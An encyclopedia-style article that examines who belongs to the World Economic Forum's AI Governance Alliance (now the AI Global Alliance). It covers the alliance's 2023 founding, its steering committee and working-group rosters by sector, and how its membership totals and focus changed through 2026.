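# Members of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance

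## How the alliance was founded in 2023 and who backed it

In June 2023, the World Economic Forum brought together companies, public bodies, universities and civil society organizations as the AI Governance Alliance to write guidance on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request). The Forum has since renamed it the AI Global Alliance. There seems to be no complete public list of its members. The partial sources are the steering committee (the senior figures who advise on the alliance's direction), the names credited at the end of its reports, the Forum's own totals and members' announcements, and they do not all count the same thing.

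### The Forum and what it means by a member

The Forum is a non-profit foundation in Geneva, best known for its annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. It was founded in 1971, and according to the World Economic Forum's *Our Institutional Framework*, the Swiss authorities gave it the status of an international organization for public-private cooperation in 2015. Much of its work goes on between the Davos meetings, in 11 thematic centres. One of these, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, hosted both 2023 summits described below. Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026) reports that the Forum announced on 4 December 2026 that its trustees had voted unanimously to offer the chair to Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank. She is due to start in the second half of March 2027. Until then, Larry Fink of BlackRock and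 André Hoffmann of Roche remain co-chairs.

The Forum calls the alliance "multistakeholder". The Global Challenges Foundation's *Multistakeholderism Filling the Global Governance Gap* (2019) explains the word as the principle of bringing together actors from several sectors of society, and prefers it to "partnership" because it implies less approval. Some multistakeholder bodies exclude governments, but the alliance includes the public sector alongside academia, civil society and the private sector, according to the World Economic Forum's *Charting a course for ethical AI governance* (2023).

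Gleckman (2016), in *Multi-stakeholder governance*, treats the Forum's multi-stakeholder model as a corporate push for a new form of global governance. He focuses on the Forum's earlier Global Redesign Initiative, which he thinks would marginalize decision-making between governments. His criticism applies only loosely to the alliance, because its stated product is guidance that no government has to follow, but it is a reason to check which sectors take part and in what numbers.

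That check has to distinguish between individual members and member organizations. An individual member is a named person, usually representing an employer. A member organization is a company, ministry, university or civil society group with at least one such person in the alliance. The World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance* page counts the two separately and lists half as many "Organizations" as "Individual Members". Elsewhere the Forum writes only "members", and readers have to infer that it means people. For example, the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Briefing Paper Series* (2024) gives more than 250 members from over 200 organizations.

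### An earlier alliance, from 2021

The Forum had set up similar bodies before. In 2019 it created a Global AI Council to steer its work on AI, with Brad Smith of Microsoft and Dara Khosrowshahi of Uber among the participants, as VentureBeat reported. On 28 January 2021 it launched the Global AI Action Alliance (GAIA), whose name is easily confused with the 2023 body's current name.

At its launch, GAIA announced that it comprised over 100 "leading companies, governments, international organizations, non-profits, and academics", according to the World Economic Forum's *Supplemental Information* (2021), a fact sheet for the press. VentureBeat reported this as more than 100 organizations, which is probably close enough, though some of the academics may have joined as individuals.

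Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM, co-chaired GAIA's steering committee with Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy that funds work on AI and data. The foundation contributed $500,000. IBM offered participating organizations its approach to AI ethics, the internal structure it uses to review applications of data and technology, and consulting help. According to VentureBeat, committee members from outside the technology industry included the OECD, UNESCO and Sharan Burrow, then head of the International Trade Union Confederation. UNICEF's executive director, Henrietta Fore, also had a seat.

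GAIA's agenda was set before ChatGPT. The launch announcement, which Finextra's *World Economic Forum launches global alliance for responsible AI* reproduces, cites controversies over facial recognition, automated decisions and COVID-19 tracking. It lists plans for a certification mark for responsible AI systems, exchanges between legislators and work on bias. Dhar complained at the launch that AI technologies "are in too few hands to shape our common future". He told Cheney (2021), in *New alliance aims to draw unheard voices into ethical AI conversation*, that one of his measures of success was seeing concrete projects within the first year.

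No known source shows that GAIA's members moved to the new alliance in 2023. GAIA still had members in June 2022, when the World Economic Forum (2022) credited a workshop with them in its blueprint for equity and inclusion in AI. The Forum's accounts of how the 2023 alliance began do not name GAIA. The history in the World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* starts with the San Francisco summit of April 2023. According to the launch announcement of June 2023, the new initiative "expands on the existing framework", which could be a reference to GAIA, but the announcement does not identify the framework.

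IBM was prominent in both bodies, and Smith, who had been on the 2019 council, endorsed the 2023 launch. This overlap is weak evidence of a merger, since a handful of large technology companies would probably turn up in any of the Forum's AI projects. Kay Firth-Butterfield's move suggests there was no merger. She ran the Forum's AI work when GAIA began, but attended the April 2023 summit as head of a separate organization, the Centre for Trustworthy Technology. GAIA's hundred or so participants therefore do not belong in any count of the 2023 alliance.

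### The San Francisco summit of April 2023

The alliance grew directly out of "Responsible AI Leadership: A Global Summit on Generative AI", which the World Economic Forum held on 26-28 April 2023 at its centre in the Presidio in San Francisco. The Forum ran the summit with AI Commons, a non-profit supported by AI practitioners, academics and NGOs. *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023), the Forum's press release after the summit, names four co-chairs: Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela of LinkedIn and Amir Banifatemi of AI Commons.

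More than 100 people took part, producing 30 recommendations that the Forum named after the site and published on 14 June. Sixteen concern the development and release of generative AI, five concern open innovation and international collaboration, and nine concern social progress. The World Economic Forum's *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023) says they came out of panels and working sessions in which participants reached consensus on "critical areas", so participants may have disagreed on the rest. Recommendation 21 asked policy-makers to consider creating a global AI governance initiative with experts from many fields, and the Forum launched its own the day after publication.

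The document ends with a long list of contributors, which is the best evidence of who was involved with the Forum just before the alliance was founded. Many were scientists and engineers. The summit's steering committee included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, with two more people from Meta and two from Google. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Salesforce, ByteDance, Palantir and Hugging Face all had staff among the contributors. Fewer contributors came from governments, but they included Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, Denmark's tech ambassador, and one official each from the US Department of State and Department of Homeland Security. Contributors from universities and civil society included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the heads of the Partnership on AI and DataKind.

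The list of credited contributors to the summit's recommendations on developing generative AI responsibly includes no one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, although it includes other Google research staff. All three were among the main frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The list does not show whether the Forum failed to invite these labs or they stayed away. Being credited means that a person took part, but it does not commit them or their employer to all 30 recommendations.

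### The launch on 15 June 2023

The Forum announced the alliance from Geneva seven weeks after the summit. In its launch release the World Economic Forum (2023) set the new body the goal of formulating and implementing practical recommendations for the design, development and deployment of generative AI, and divided the work into three areas:

- safe systems and technologies
- sustainable applications and transformation
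- resilient governance and regulation

The release gives few details of what any of these involved. The Forum's October 2023 article gives more on regulation and safety. The alliance meant to use what its working groups learned to inform national and international policy. It also hoped to build consensus around "safety guardrails", roughly the limits that developers place on what a system can do.

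Li and Jurgens (2023), two of the Forum's managers, argued in *We must come together to ensure an AI future* that industry leaders, governments, academic institutions and civil society organizations needed to build governance frameworks together. The release's outside endorsements, however, all came from large American technology companies.

| Company | Who spoke for it | What the endorsement stressed |
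|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Brad Smith, vice-chair and president | Governing AI "at the pace of technological change", with industry, governments and civil society in one forum |
| Google | Kent Walker, president of global affairs | Developing AI "boldly and responsibly", and new frameworks worked out with governments and civil society |
| Meta | Nick Clegg, president of global affairs | Open development, and new voices in the debate |
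| IBM | Gary Cohn, vice-chairman | Ethical guardrails and policy frameworks, to which IBM would contribute its own expertise |

Clegg's statement is the most pointed of the four. He said powerful technologies should be developed openly and "not just behind-closed-doors in Silicon Valley". He seems to be taking a position in the ongoing dispute over whether companies should release their models for anyone to use and modify, or keep them in-house. The other three statements are similar, though Smith and Cohn both present AI as something to govern, while Walker puts more weight on opportunity. None of the four mentions a specific rule they would accept.

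The speakers had also changed since April, when Meta and Google sent research scientists and engineering directors to the Presidio. Now their heads of global affairs spoke for them. This is normal for a press release, but it suggests that the companies backed the project at a senior level. None of the four speakers said in their statements that their company had joined as a member, though Cohn came closest to promising anything.

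Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the companies quoted in the release, but this does not show that they refused to join. OpenAI was not one of the public backers on the first day, but the World Economic Forum's *Our Partners* page lists Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, on the steering committee, so the company joined later.

The 2023 release also gives no membership figure, whereas GAIA had prominently advertised its more than 100 participants in 2021. The Forum instead used the 2023 release to invite businesses, academics and regulators to contribute, which suggests that it was still recruiting. Nobody outside the Forum can say how many members the alliance had on 15 June 2023, or whether it had any beyond the companies that endorsed it.

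### The summit of November 2023

Five months later, on 13-15 November, the Forum held a second meeting in San Francisco, the AI Governance Summit, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Summit* (2023) page. Cathy Li, the Forum's head of AI, said in a World Economic Forum (2023) podcast that one summit that year had not been enough because governments had moved quickly in the autumn: the United States had issued an executive order on AI, the G7 had agreed a code of conduct for developers, and 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety.

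The argument over openness resumed in November. The World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023) lists among its main takeaways the need for clear definitions in the debate over open-source models and for wider access to data and computing power in poorer countries. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, told the podcast that his biggest fear was "stifling regulation", and that governments should regulate applications such as medical devices, not the underlying technology. Brookings' *The future of the world is intelligent* (2023), a participant's account, reports much the same argument from one session. Khalfan Belhoul of the Dubai Future Foundation was more concerned with what the alliance would do next. He acknowledged the common criticism that large gatherings are all talk, and suggested that the alliance start with a pilot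 project in a single sector.

The Forum reported that "more than 200" leaders attended this summit. They came from the alliance and from what the Forum called the broader AI community, so the figure includes people who did not belong to the alliance. In the published podcast transcript, Li appears to say that all 200 came from the alliance, but speech-recognition software produced the text, and a few words later it has her referring to "the broader air ecosystem". She was almost certainly repeating the wording of the press release.

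*Responsible AI governance can be achieved through multistakeholder collaboration*, a World Economic Forum article written just before the meeting, states that the alliance "comprises over 200 influential voices" and gives the expected attendance at the summit as over 180. "Voices" presumably means individual members. If so, this is the earliest indication of the alliance's size, and it counts people, whereas the "over 200" that the Forum published in January 2024 counts organizations.

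## Who belonged in January 2024

The Forum published its first membership total for the alliance in January 2024, alongside three papers on generative AI released during the Davos meeting. The alliance had over 250 members from more than 200 organizations, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance* page for the papers, and they came from six continents, according to the Forum's introduction to the series. Li (2024), in *AI Governance Alliance unveils inaugural report on equitable AI strategies*, gives a less precise count of "over 200 organizations and thought leaders", which mixes organizations with people.

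Most of the 250 can probably be identified. The series names 17 steering committee members and, at the end of the three papers, 230 different working group members. Nobody is in both groups, for a total of 247 people from roughly 180 organizations. That is close to the Forum's total for people but about 20 short of its total for organizations. If the Forum counted correctly, at least 20 or so organizations had a member the series doesn't name.

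The claim about six continents is correct, but Africa and South America are barely represented. The only African institutions among the 180 are Rwandan. South America is represented by the head of a research centre in Chile and a Brazilian diplomat posted to San Francisco.

### The steering committee

The World Economic Forum's January 2024 series lists all 17 members of the original committee. Thirteen of them also appear on the Forum's later list, which is some evidence that the circulating copy of the series is accurate.

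| Type | Members in January 2024 |
|---|---|
| Companies (11) | Nick Clegg (Meta), Gary Cohn (IBM), Orit Gadiesh (Bain & Company), Daphne Koller (Insitro), Anna Makanju (OpenAI), Durga Malladi (Qualcomm), Andrew Ng (DeepLearning.AI), Sabastian Niles (Salesforce), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Mustafa Suleyman (Inflection AI), Kent Walker (Google) |
| Governments (3) | Paula Ingabire (Rwanda), Omar Sultan Al Olama (United Arab Emirates), Josephine Teo (Singapore) |
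| Universities (3) | Sadie Creese (Oxford), Xue Lan (Tsinghua), Lynne Parker (Tennessee) |

All 11 companies are American, and some are not AI developers. Bain is a consulting firm, Qualcomm designs chips and Insitro uses machine learning to look for drugs. The four executives who endorsed the alliance at its launch, Clegg, Cohn, Smith and Walker, all have seats on the committee, so their companies did join. Nobody on the committee works for an organization in the European Union, although the EU was then finishing the world's most far-reaching AI law.

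No committee member comes from a civil society group either. This seems deliberate, since the Forum's description of the committee mentions only "leaders from the public and private sectors along with academia". Yet the foreword to the same series calls it vital to give a seat at the table to people whom AI governance discussions usually leave out. GAIA, the Forum's 2021 alliance, did better, with a foundation president and a trade union leader on its committee.

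The committee's job was to guide the direction of the alliance and its working groups. In the press release that the World Economic Forum (2024) issued with the papers on 18 January, two of the three ministers explained why their governments took part. Ingabire said Rwanda wanted to make sure that it and its region "do not play catch up" on AI governance and access. She also announced that Rwanda would host a summit on AI in Africa with the Forum in late 2024, to work out a common strategy for the continent. Al Olama spoke more generally about making the benefits of AI available to everyone.

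### The three working groups

Most members belonged to one of three working groups, which matched the three areas of work that the Forum had announced at the launch.

The Safe Systems and Technologies group sought agreement on which safeguards developers should build into foundation models (large models that other companies adapt to their own uses) and how to release those models responsibly. Its first output was the World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024, "the safety paper").

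The Responsible Applications and Transformation group studied how organizations adopt generative AI, including which uses create value and how those uses change a business. It worked on the World Economic Forum's business paper, *Unlocking Value from Generative AI* (2024).

The Resilient Governance and Regulation group compared national approaches to AI and looked for ways to make countries' rules compatible. It was also responsible for equity and global access. Its paper was the World Economic Forum's *Generative AI Governance* (2024).

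At the end of each paper, the Forum thanks the working group members for the many hours they spent commenting on drafts. They were therefore mainly reviewers. The Forum's staff and the consultants described at the end of this section most likely wrote the drafts.

Companies chose different people for different groups. Workday, which makes software for personnel and finance departments, had its vice-president for corporate affairs in the governance group, its chief technology officer in the business group and a vice-president for engineering in the safety group. The governance list has many general counsels and heads of public policy, and the business list has many chief technology, data and strategy officers. The safety list has more engineers, security officers and computer scientists. Only five people are on more than one list, and only one, Uthman Ali, an AI ethics specialist at BP, is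 on all three.

Twenty-seven of the contributors to the Presidio recommendations, which came out of the San Francisco summit of April 2023, also appear on the January 2024 lists. Among them is Amir Banifatemi of AI Commons, who had co-chaired the summit. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who once ran the Forum's AI work, is also listed, as a research fellow at the University of Texas. The best-known scientists from the summit, including Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell, are not on the lists.

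### The contributor lists by type of employer

The table sorts the working group members by the employer the Forum lists next to each name. It leaves out the Forum's own staff, the production team, and the IBM and Accenture staff whom the Forum credits separately.

| Type of employer | Safety paper | Business paper | Governance paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 39 | 62 | 37 | 138 |
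| *of which consulting firms* | *4* | *3* | *3* | *10* |
| Universities and research institutes | 13 | 12 | 15 | 40 |
| Non-profits and foundations | 9 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| National governments | 0 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Other bodies | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 61 | 90 | 85 | 236 |

The total is 236 and not 230 because it counts people once for each list they are on.

Some of these classifications could have gone another way:

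- "Other bodies" covers three people from trade associations, five from national Centres for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (partners of the Forum's own centre of that name), and one each from Dubai's electricity and water utility, the European Parliament, UNICEF and INTERPOL.
- Research institutes with substantial public funding, such as the Alan Turing Institute in London and Mila in Montreal, are with the universities. Privately founded ones, such as the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, are with the non-profits.
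- The Canadian pension investor CPP Investments and the brokerage China Securities count as companies, although both have ties to a state.
- "Consulting firms" means only Accenture, Bain, BCG, EY and PwC. Engineering consultancies such as Arup and IT services companies such as Cognizant are ordinary companies here, and so is IBM.

None of this changes the overall proportions much. Companies supplied 58% of the entries. Moving the national centres, the Dubai utility and the European Parliament official into the government row would raise that row from 15 entries to 22, still only 9% of the total.

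The differences between the groups are larger. Companies account for 69% of the names on the business list and 64% on the safety list, but only 44% on the governance list, which includes almost all the government officials. The safety list has no government officials, so the group that discussed which safeguards developers should build into their models included developers, their customers, academics and some non-profits, but no regulators.

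### Companies

The AI developers on the lists include Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Web Services and IBM from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Tencent and Huawei from China. Cohere's member was Sara Hooker, its head of research, who had contributed to the Presidio recommendations.

But developers are a minority of the companies. Many more are customers or potential customers, including BP, PepsiCo, Siemens, UBS, Zurich Insurance, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the group that runs most IKEA stores. Others are investors, such as Sequoia Capital, or start-ups that sell tools for supervising AI, such as Credo AI. Such start-ups have an obvious commercial interest in guidance that other companies should supervise their AI more closely.

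Nine companies had someone in all three groups: BP, Credo AI, EY, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, SAP, Scale AI and Workday. Among the consulting firms, EY was on every list and Accenture, BCG and PwC were on two each. Bain's chief executive, Manny Maceda, was in the business group while its chairman sat on the steering committee. McKinsey, Deloitte and KPMG were on none of the lists.

Membership seems to have had some influence on the content of the business paper. The World Economic Forum includes six case studies of generative AI use, and five feature a company that had someone in the working group: Brex, IKEA, Google, Synthesia with PepsiCo, and IBM with NASA. Those five are all success stories. The sixth case study features Insilico Medicine, a drug discovery company that had no one in the group. Readers can't assume the six are a neutral sample, although it is natural to ask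 members for examples.

### Governments and international bodies

The 13 national officials on the governance list came from 12 countries. Japan's member was a director in the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, Germany's was a director in the digital ministry, and Estonia's was the government's chief data officer. Brazil's was its deputy consul-general in San Francisco, who had also been at the April 2023 summit. The most senior of the 13 by title was Armenia's first deputy minister for high-tech industry. Qatar had an adviser in this group and another in the business group, which had only one other national official, from the Serbian prime minister's office.

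The United Arab Emirates probably had the strongest presence of any state. Al Olama sat on the steering committee, and an official from his office was in the governance group. The business group included the head of the country's Fourth Industrial Revolution centre and the head of digital matters at the Dubai utility.

Dan Nechita was the only member from the EU institutions. He ran the office of Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, so Nechita knew the law well.

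### Civil society

The 31 entries for non-profits and foundations cover very different organizations. The Center for AI Safety, whose director Dan Hendrycks was in the governance group, works mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute also works on those risks and had one person in the safety group and another in the business group. The Center for Democracy and Technology works on digital rights, and WITNESS works on using video to document human rights abuses. Creative Commons, DataKind and the Center for Humane Technology also took part.

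These groups would not agree on what to regulate first. The World Economic Forum's governance paper describes the dispute between people who put existential risk first and people who want to deal with present harms, and gives arguments for and against each position. It cites a 2023 statement by Hendrycks's organization as an example of the first view. The paper does not choose between the two, which would have been hard with such a mixed membership.

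"Civil society" would only loosely describe the whole row, which includes IEEE, an engineers' association that sets technical standards, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a pharmaceutical company. None of the lists includes a trade union or a consumer organization. This absence matters most for the business paper, which discusses job losses and how to manage a workforce through the change. Most of the people who commented on its drafts were executives.

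### Who is missing

OpenAI had a seat on the steering committee through Makanju, but none of its staff are on the three lists. The same was true of Qualcomm, DeepLearning.AI and Inflection AI. OpenAI may have preferred to advise on the alliance's direction and leave the drafting to others.

Anthropic is not on the committee or any list. Google's three working group members worked on policy, responsible innovation and engineering, and the Forum does not identify any of them as Google DeepMind staff. So of the three main frontier labs, two had no visible part in the working groups and the third had at most an indirect one. Meta and Microsoft had people in the safety group, one from legislation and policy and one from responsible AI.

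No US federal, British or Chinese government official appears on any of the lists or on the committee. Two US federal officials had contributed to the World Economic Forum's Presidio recommendations seven months earlier, but neither is on the January lists. Britain's closest equivalent is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. Chinese participants included professors from Tsinghua and Peking universities and staff from several companies. The alliance wanted to make national rules compatible, but it was working without visible input from the governments of the two countries with the most advanced AI industries.

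An organization missing from the lists may still have been a member. In all three papers the Forum also thanks contributors "not captured below", and the shortfall of about 20 organizations suggests that it left out a fair number of members. Some of them may have joined without commenting on a draft. Being listed is more reliable evidence of membership. For example, the Technical University of Munich's notice *Prof. Gasser is part of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance* confirms that Urs Gasser, who is on the governance list, was a member.

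### IBM and Accenture as knowledge partners

IBM Consulting and Accenture had a larger role than the other companies. The Forum led the alliance "in collaboration with IBM Consulting and Accenture as knowledge partners", according to the foreword to the Forum's series, which an executive from each firm and two of the Forum's managers signed. IBM Consulting helped to lead the safety and business groups, and Accenture helped to lead the governance group.

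The partners also supplied the project fellows, whom the Forum credits directly below its own staff and ahead of the working group. The safety paper has seven and the business paper eight, all from IBM, and the governance paper has six, all from Accenture. Jennifer Kirkwood, a partner at IBM, worked on two papers, so there were 20 fellows. That count excludes Genta Ando of the Japan External Trade Organization, a government-backed body, whom the Forum also calls a project fellow at the end of the governance paper but lists apart from the other six.

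None of the papers describes what a fellow did. The best clue is the World Economic Forum's profile of Heather Domin, one of the eight fellows on the business paper. According to the profile, she provided "executive and research leadership" on generative AI research as a Forum fellow and leads IBM's responsible AI initiatives. The fellows therefore probably did much of the research and writing while still working for their firms.

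IBM had 16 people on the business paper and 10 on the safety paper, counting its fellows, its one working group member and other staff whom the Forum thanks. Accenture had 12 on the governance paper. No other company had more than two on any paper. IBM and Accenture both sell advice on how to adopt AI, which is the subject of the business paper. That interest does not make the advice wrong, but IBM also helped lead the group, supplied the fellows and commented on the drafts, and its vice-chairman sat on the committee that guided the whole alliance.

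## How the membership grew and changed from 2024 to 2026

By November 2026, the World Economic Forum reported that the alliance had over 1,200 individual members from over 600 organizations. If that count and the January 2024 count are both right, the number of people grew almost fivefold and the number of organizations threefold. But the totals in between are hard to reconcile, and the lists of people credited in the alliance's reports grew much less.

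### The reported totals

The least well-supported membership figure, over 350 organizations, circulated after the alliance's community meeting in San Francisco in May 2024. The Forum is not known to have confirmed it.

*World Economic Forum*, Digital Watch's profile of the Forum's digital work, reports that the Alliance has over 600 members from more than 460 organizations. The Forum probably supplied the text, since the profile often refers to the Forum as "we". The profile is undated, but it mentions the Forum's annual meeting of January 2025 and refers to an award announcement later that year as upcoming, so the count is probably from the first half of 2025.

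In November 2026, two pages of the alliance's website gave different totals. The home page gave 1,200 and 600, while the World Economic Forum's page about the alliance's history gave "over 603 members from more than 500 organizations". The second pair looks older because it is close to the Digital Watch count and nearly matches the 2025 totals in GKToday's *AI Governance Alliance (AIGA)*, an unofficial reference entry. The timeline on the history page runs to June 2026, so the Forum seems to have kept adding events without revising the totals above them.

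| Date of count | Individual members | Organizations | Members per organization | Where the count appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | over 250 | over 200 | 1.25 | The Forum's briefing papers |
| Mid-2024 | not given | over 350 | unknown | Unconfirmed |
| Probably early 2025 | over 600 | over 460 | 1.3 | Digital Watch |
| Probably 2025 | over 603 | over 500 | 1.2 | World Economic Forum, history page |
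| By November 2026 | over 1,200 | over 600 | 2 | World Economic Forum, home page |

Rounding can't explain the jump in the ratio of people to organizations from about 1.2 to 2. The names in the January 2024 papers give a ratio of about 1.4, so the ratio calculated from the Forum's rounded totals is probably accurate to within about 0.2. If taken at face value, the last two rows mean that the alliance gained about 600 people but only about 100 organizations. Either most of the new people work for organizations that already belonged, or each new organization sent about six people.

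A mundane explanation is that companies send different specialists to different working groups, as Workday did in January 2024, and the alliance now has seven tracks where it once had three groups. The Forum may also have changed whom it counts as a member. The ratio can't distinguish between these possibilities or show how evenly members are spread across organizations. An average of two could mean two people from every organization, or dozens from a few large companies and one from nearly every other organization.

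The Forum's other totals are also hard to reconcile. The alliance is one of several initiatives of the Forum's Centre for AI Excellence, but the Forum's *Initiatives* page lists "400+" partners across all of the centre's initiatives, fewer than the 600 organizations in the alliance alone. The *Centre for AI Excellence* page lists more than 200 business partners, 20 governments and 70 start-ups and innovators. "Partner" may be a narrower category than "member organization", or some of these numbers may be old.

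### The working groups grew much less

The contributor lists are a partial check on the totals. In October 2024 the governance group had over 110 members, according to the foreword to the World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024). The paper lists 106 of them, up from 85 in January.

The January 2024 safety paper listed 61 members of the Safe Systems and Technologies working group. Two later lists for the group appear in World Economic Forum reports on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). *AI Agents in Action* (2025) lists 70 contributors, and its sequel, *AI Agents in Action* (2026), lists 73. These counts exclude staff from the Forum and its consulting partner.

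This group grew by about a fifth while the alliance as a whole supposedly grew almost fivefold. If the Forum's total is right, most of the newer members must be in other tracks or belong without reviewing drafts. The group is also stable, since 61 of the 70 people listed in November 2025 appear again in May 2026. Companies supplied 47 of the 73 names on the latest list, or 64%, the same share as in January 2024.

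### The steering committee

The committee has shrunk from 17 people to 15, and 13 of the 15 were already members in January 2024. Joel Kaplan took over Meta's seat from Nick Clegg. Google gained a second seat, held by Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, and Kent Walker kept the first.

Three people left without an obvious successor. Mustafa Suleyman moved from Inflection AI to Microsoft in March 2024, and Microsoft already had Brad Smith on the committee. When Daphne Koller left, the committee lost its only company that uses AI mainly for drug research. Lynne Parker was the only academic from an American university, and the two remaining academics are from Oxford and Tsinghua.

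The balance between sectors has hardly changed. Ten of the committee's 15 members are from American companies, three are government ministers and two are academics. The committee still has no members from civil society or from organizations in the European Union. The World Economic Forum describes it as "composed of organizations pioneering AI inventions", but that description doesn't fit the three governments and the consulting firm represented on it.

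The job titles on the Forum's list are unreliable. Josephine Teo still appears as Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, although Singapore renamed that ministry in July 2024. The list also includes Kaplan, who replaced Clegg at Meta in early 2025, so the Forum must have edited it after Teo's title changed without correcting her entry. The entry for OpenAI's Anna Makanju is therefore only weak evidence that she still has the job shown.

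### The new name and the new centre

The Forum doesn't seem to have announced the change from AI Governance Alliance to AI Global Alliance, and the abbreviation, AIGA, stayed the same. The first of the two agent reports, which the Forum dates to 27 November 2025, still has the old name, while the second, from May 2026, has the new one.

The change may have started a little earlier. Cathy Li's author biography in *How can we take AI to the edge of possibility?* already calls the group the AI Global Alliance, and a copy of that page appears to date from November 2025. Most likely, the Forum switched names around the end of 2025 and some reports kept using the old name. The Forum has since applied the new name retroactively, so its timeline now begins with the "Launch of the AI Global Alliance" in June 2023.

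The move to the Centre for AI Excellence came first, probably in the middle or second half of 2025. In October 2024 Li was still deputy head of the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which had run the alliance from the start. The World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), published on 5 September 2025, still describes that centre as the home of the Forum's technology work, but an annual report describes the year before it comes out. By the November report Li was head of the Centre for AI Excellence.

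### From three groups to seven tracks

The alliance added a fourth area of work by early 2025 and now has seven. The Forum doesn't say which track succeeded which group, so the table matches them by subject.

| January 2024 | Early 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Systems and Technologies | Safe Systems and Technologies | Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities |
| Responsible Applications and Transformation | AI Transformation of Industries | AI Transformation of Industries |
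| Resilient Governance and Regulation | Resilient Governance and Regulation | Resilient AI Governance and Regulation |
| | AI Competitiveness through Regional Collaboration | AI Competitiveness through Regional Collaboration |
| | | AI-First Enterprises |
| | | MINDS |
| | | AI and Energy |

MINDS (Meaningful, Intelligent, Novel, and Deployable Solutions) is more an awards programme than a working group. It recognizes businesses that have used AI effectively, and its first cohort had 18 winning solutions. AI-First Enterprises studies how companies built around AI change jobs and operations. AI and Energy covers how much electricity AI uses and how AI can help save energy.

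The words "safe" and "responsible" no longer appear in the titles of two tracks, and the alliance's own title no longer includes "governance". In 2023 the alliance's stated goal was to make recommendations for the design, development and deployment of generative AI. The World Economic Forum now puts "responsible and impactful AI adoption" first, to transform industries and "strengthen national competitiveness", and mentions better governance later in the same sentence. The competitiveness track now covers global access to AI, which the governance group handled in January 2024.

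The reports have also shifted toward companies that use AI. On 21 January 2025 the Forum launched a series on AI in different industries. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing AI Transformation* (2025) presents the series as help with adopting AI responsibly and at scale. The executives quoted in the release, which Digitalisation World's *Advancing AI transformation* reproduces, run PepsiCo and Siemens, two companies that mainly use AI. The endorsements at the alliance's launch all came from large technology companies.

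The alliance published seven reports between January and June 2026. Five are about how organizations adopt AI, and two are about how countries can secure their own AI capacity. Its last report mainly about regulation was the governance paper of October 2024.

The alliance still works on governance. The regulation track still exists, and the two agent reports discuss oversight and accountability at length. The alliance was also already interested in adoption in January 2024, when the business group had the longest contributor list of the three. But the kind of governance it works on has changed, as the frontier track shows. The World Economic Forum's *Frontier AI Systems and Capabilities* page describes a track for chief science officers and developers who seek consensus on deploying advanced systems safely. The only publication on that page is the May 2026 playbook, whose main tool is an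 "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile". A company uses this record to set out what a particular agent may do in a particular workflow, who is accountable for it and when people must review that permission. The profile could be useful to a bank or an insurer, but it has little to do with how a frontier lab trains or tests a new model before release.

The consulting firms involved have also changed. The World Economic Forum's *Our Reports* page lists Accenture as the partner on six later publications, Capgemini on three, Bain on two, and KPMG and Kearney on one each. It doesn't list IBM, which was a knowledge partner alongside Accenture in January 2024, as the partner on any of them. IBM had 10 people on the January 2024 safety paper and one on each agent report, compared with Capgemini's five on each. KPMG was on none of the January 2024 lists but worked on a paper about national competitiveness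 a year later. Bain, which has a steering committee seat, worked on both 2026 reports about countries' AI capacity.

### Frontier labs in the later reports

OpenAI still had nobody on the governance group's list in October 2024. By November 2025 it had joined the work on agents through Claudia Fischer, who works on public policy planning. Fischer is also on the May 2026 list. OpenAI's known contribution comes from policy staff, in a group the Forum describes as a meeting of chief science officers and AI producers.

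None of the three lists includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Mistral (the French developer) or xAI (Elon Musk's company). Google is on all three, but the Forum gives its contributors' employer only as Google. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Tencent are also on all three, and Huawei and ByteDance are on both agent lists. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, contributed in November 2025 but not in May 2026.

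The four companies could still belong to the alliance despite these absences, because it has published about a dozen other reports since January 2024 and the Forum doesn't credit every member. Still, Anthropic's absence from both agent reports is notable because both cite its documents. The Forum cites Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, and the system cards in which Anthropic describes its models.

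*Anthropic Joins Global Alliance for Responsible AI*, a trade article in The Technology Express, reports that Anthropic signed an agreement to join "a global artificial intelligence alliance". It doesn't mention the Forum or any other member, and it quotes nobody. The article could be about a different body, so it is not usable evidence that Anthropic joined the AI Governance Alliance.

### Governments in the later reports

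The governance group's October 2024 list has 14 national officials from 13 countries, up from 13 officials from 12 countries in January. Germany no longer has an official on the list, so at least two of the 13 countries are new. Mark Schaan, Canada's deputy secretary to the cabinet for AI, may be the most senior by rank. Switzerland has two officials, and Italy, Malaysia, Azerbaijan and Australia have one each.

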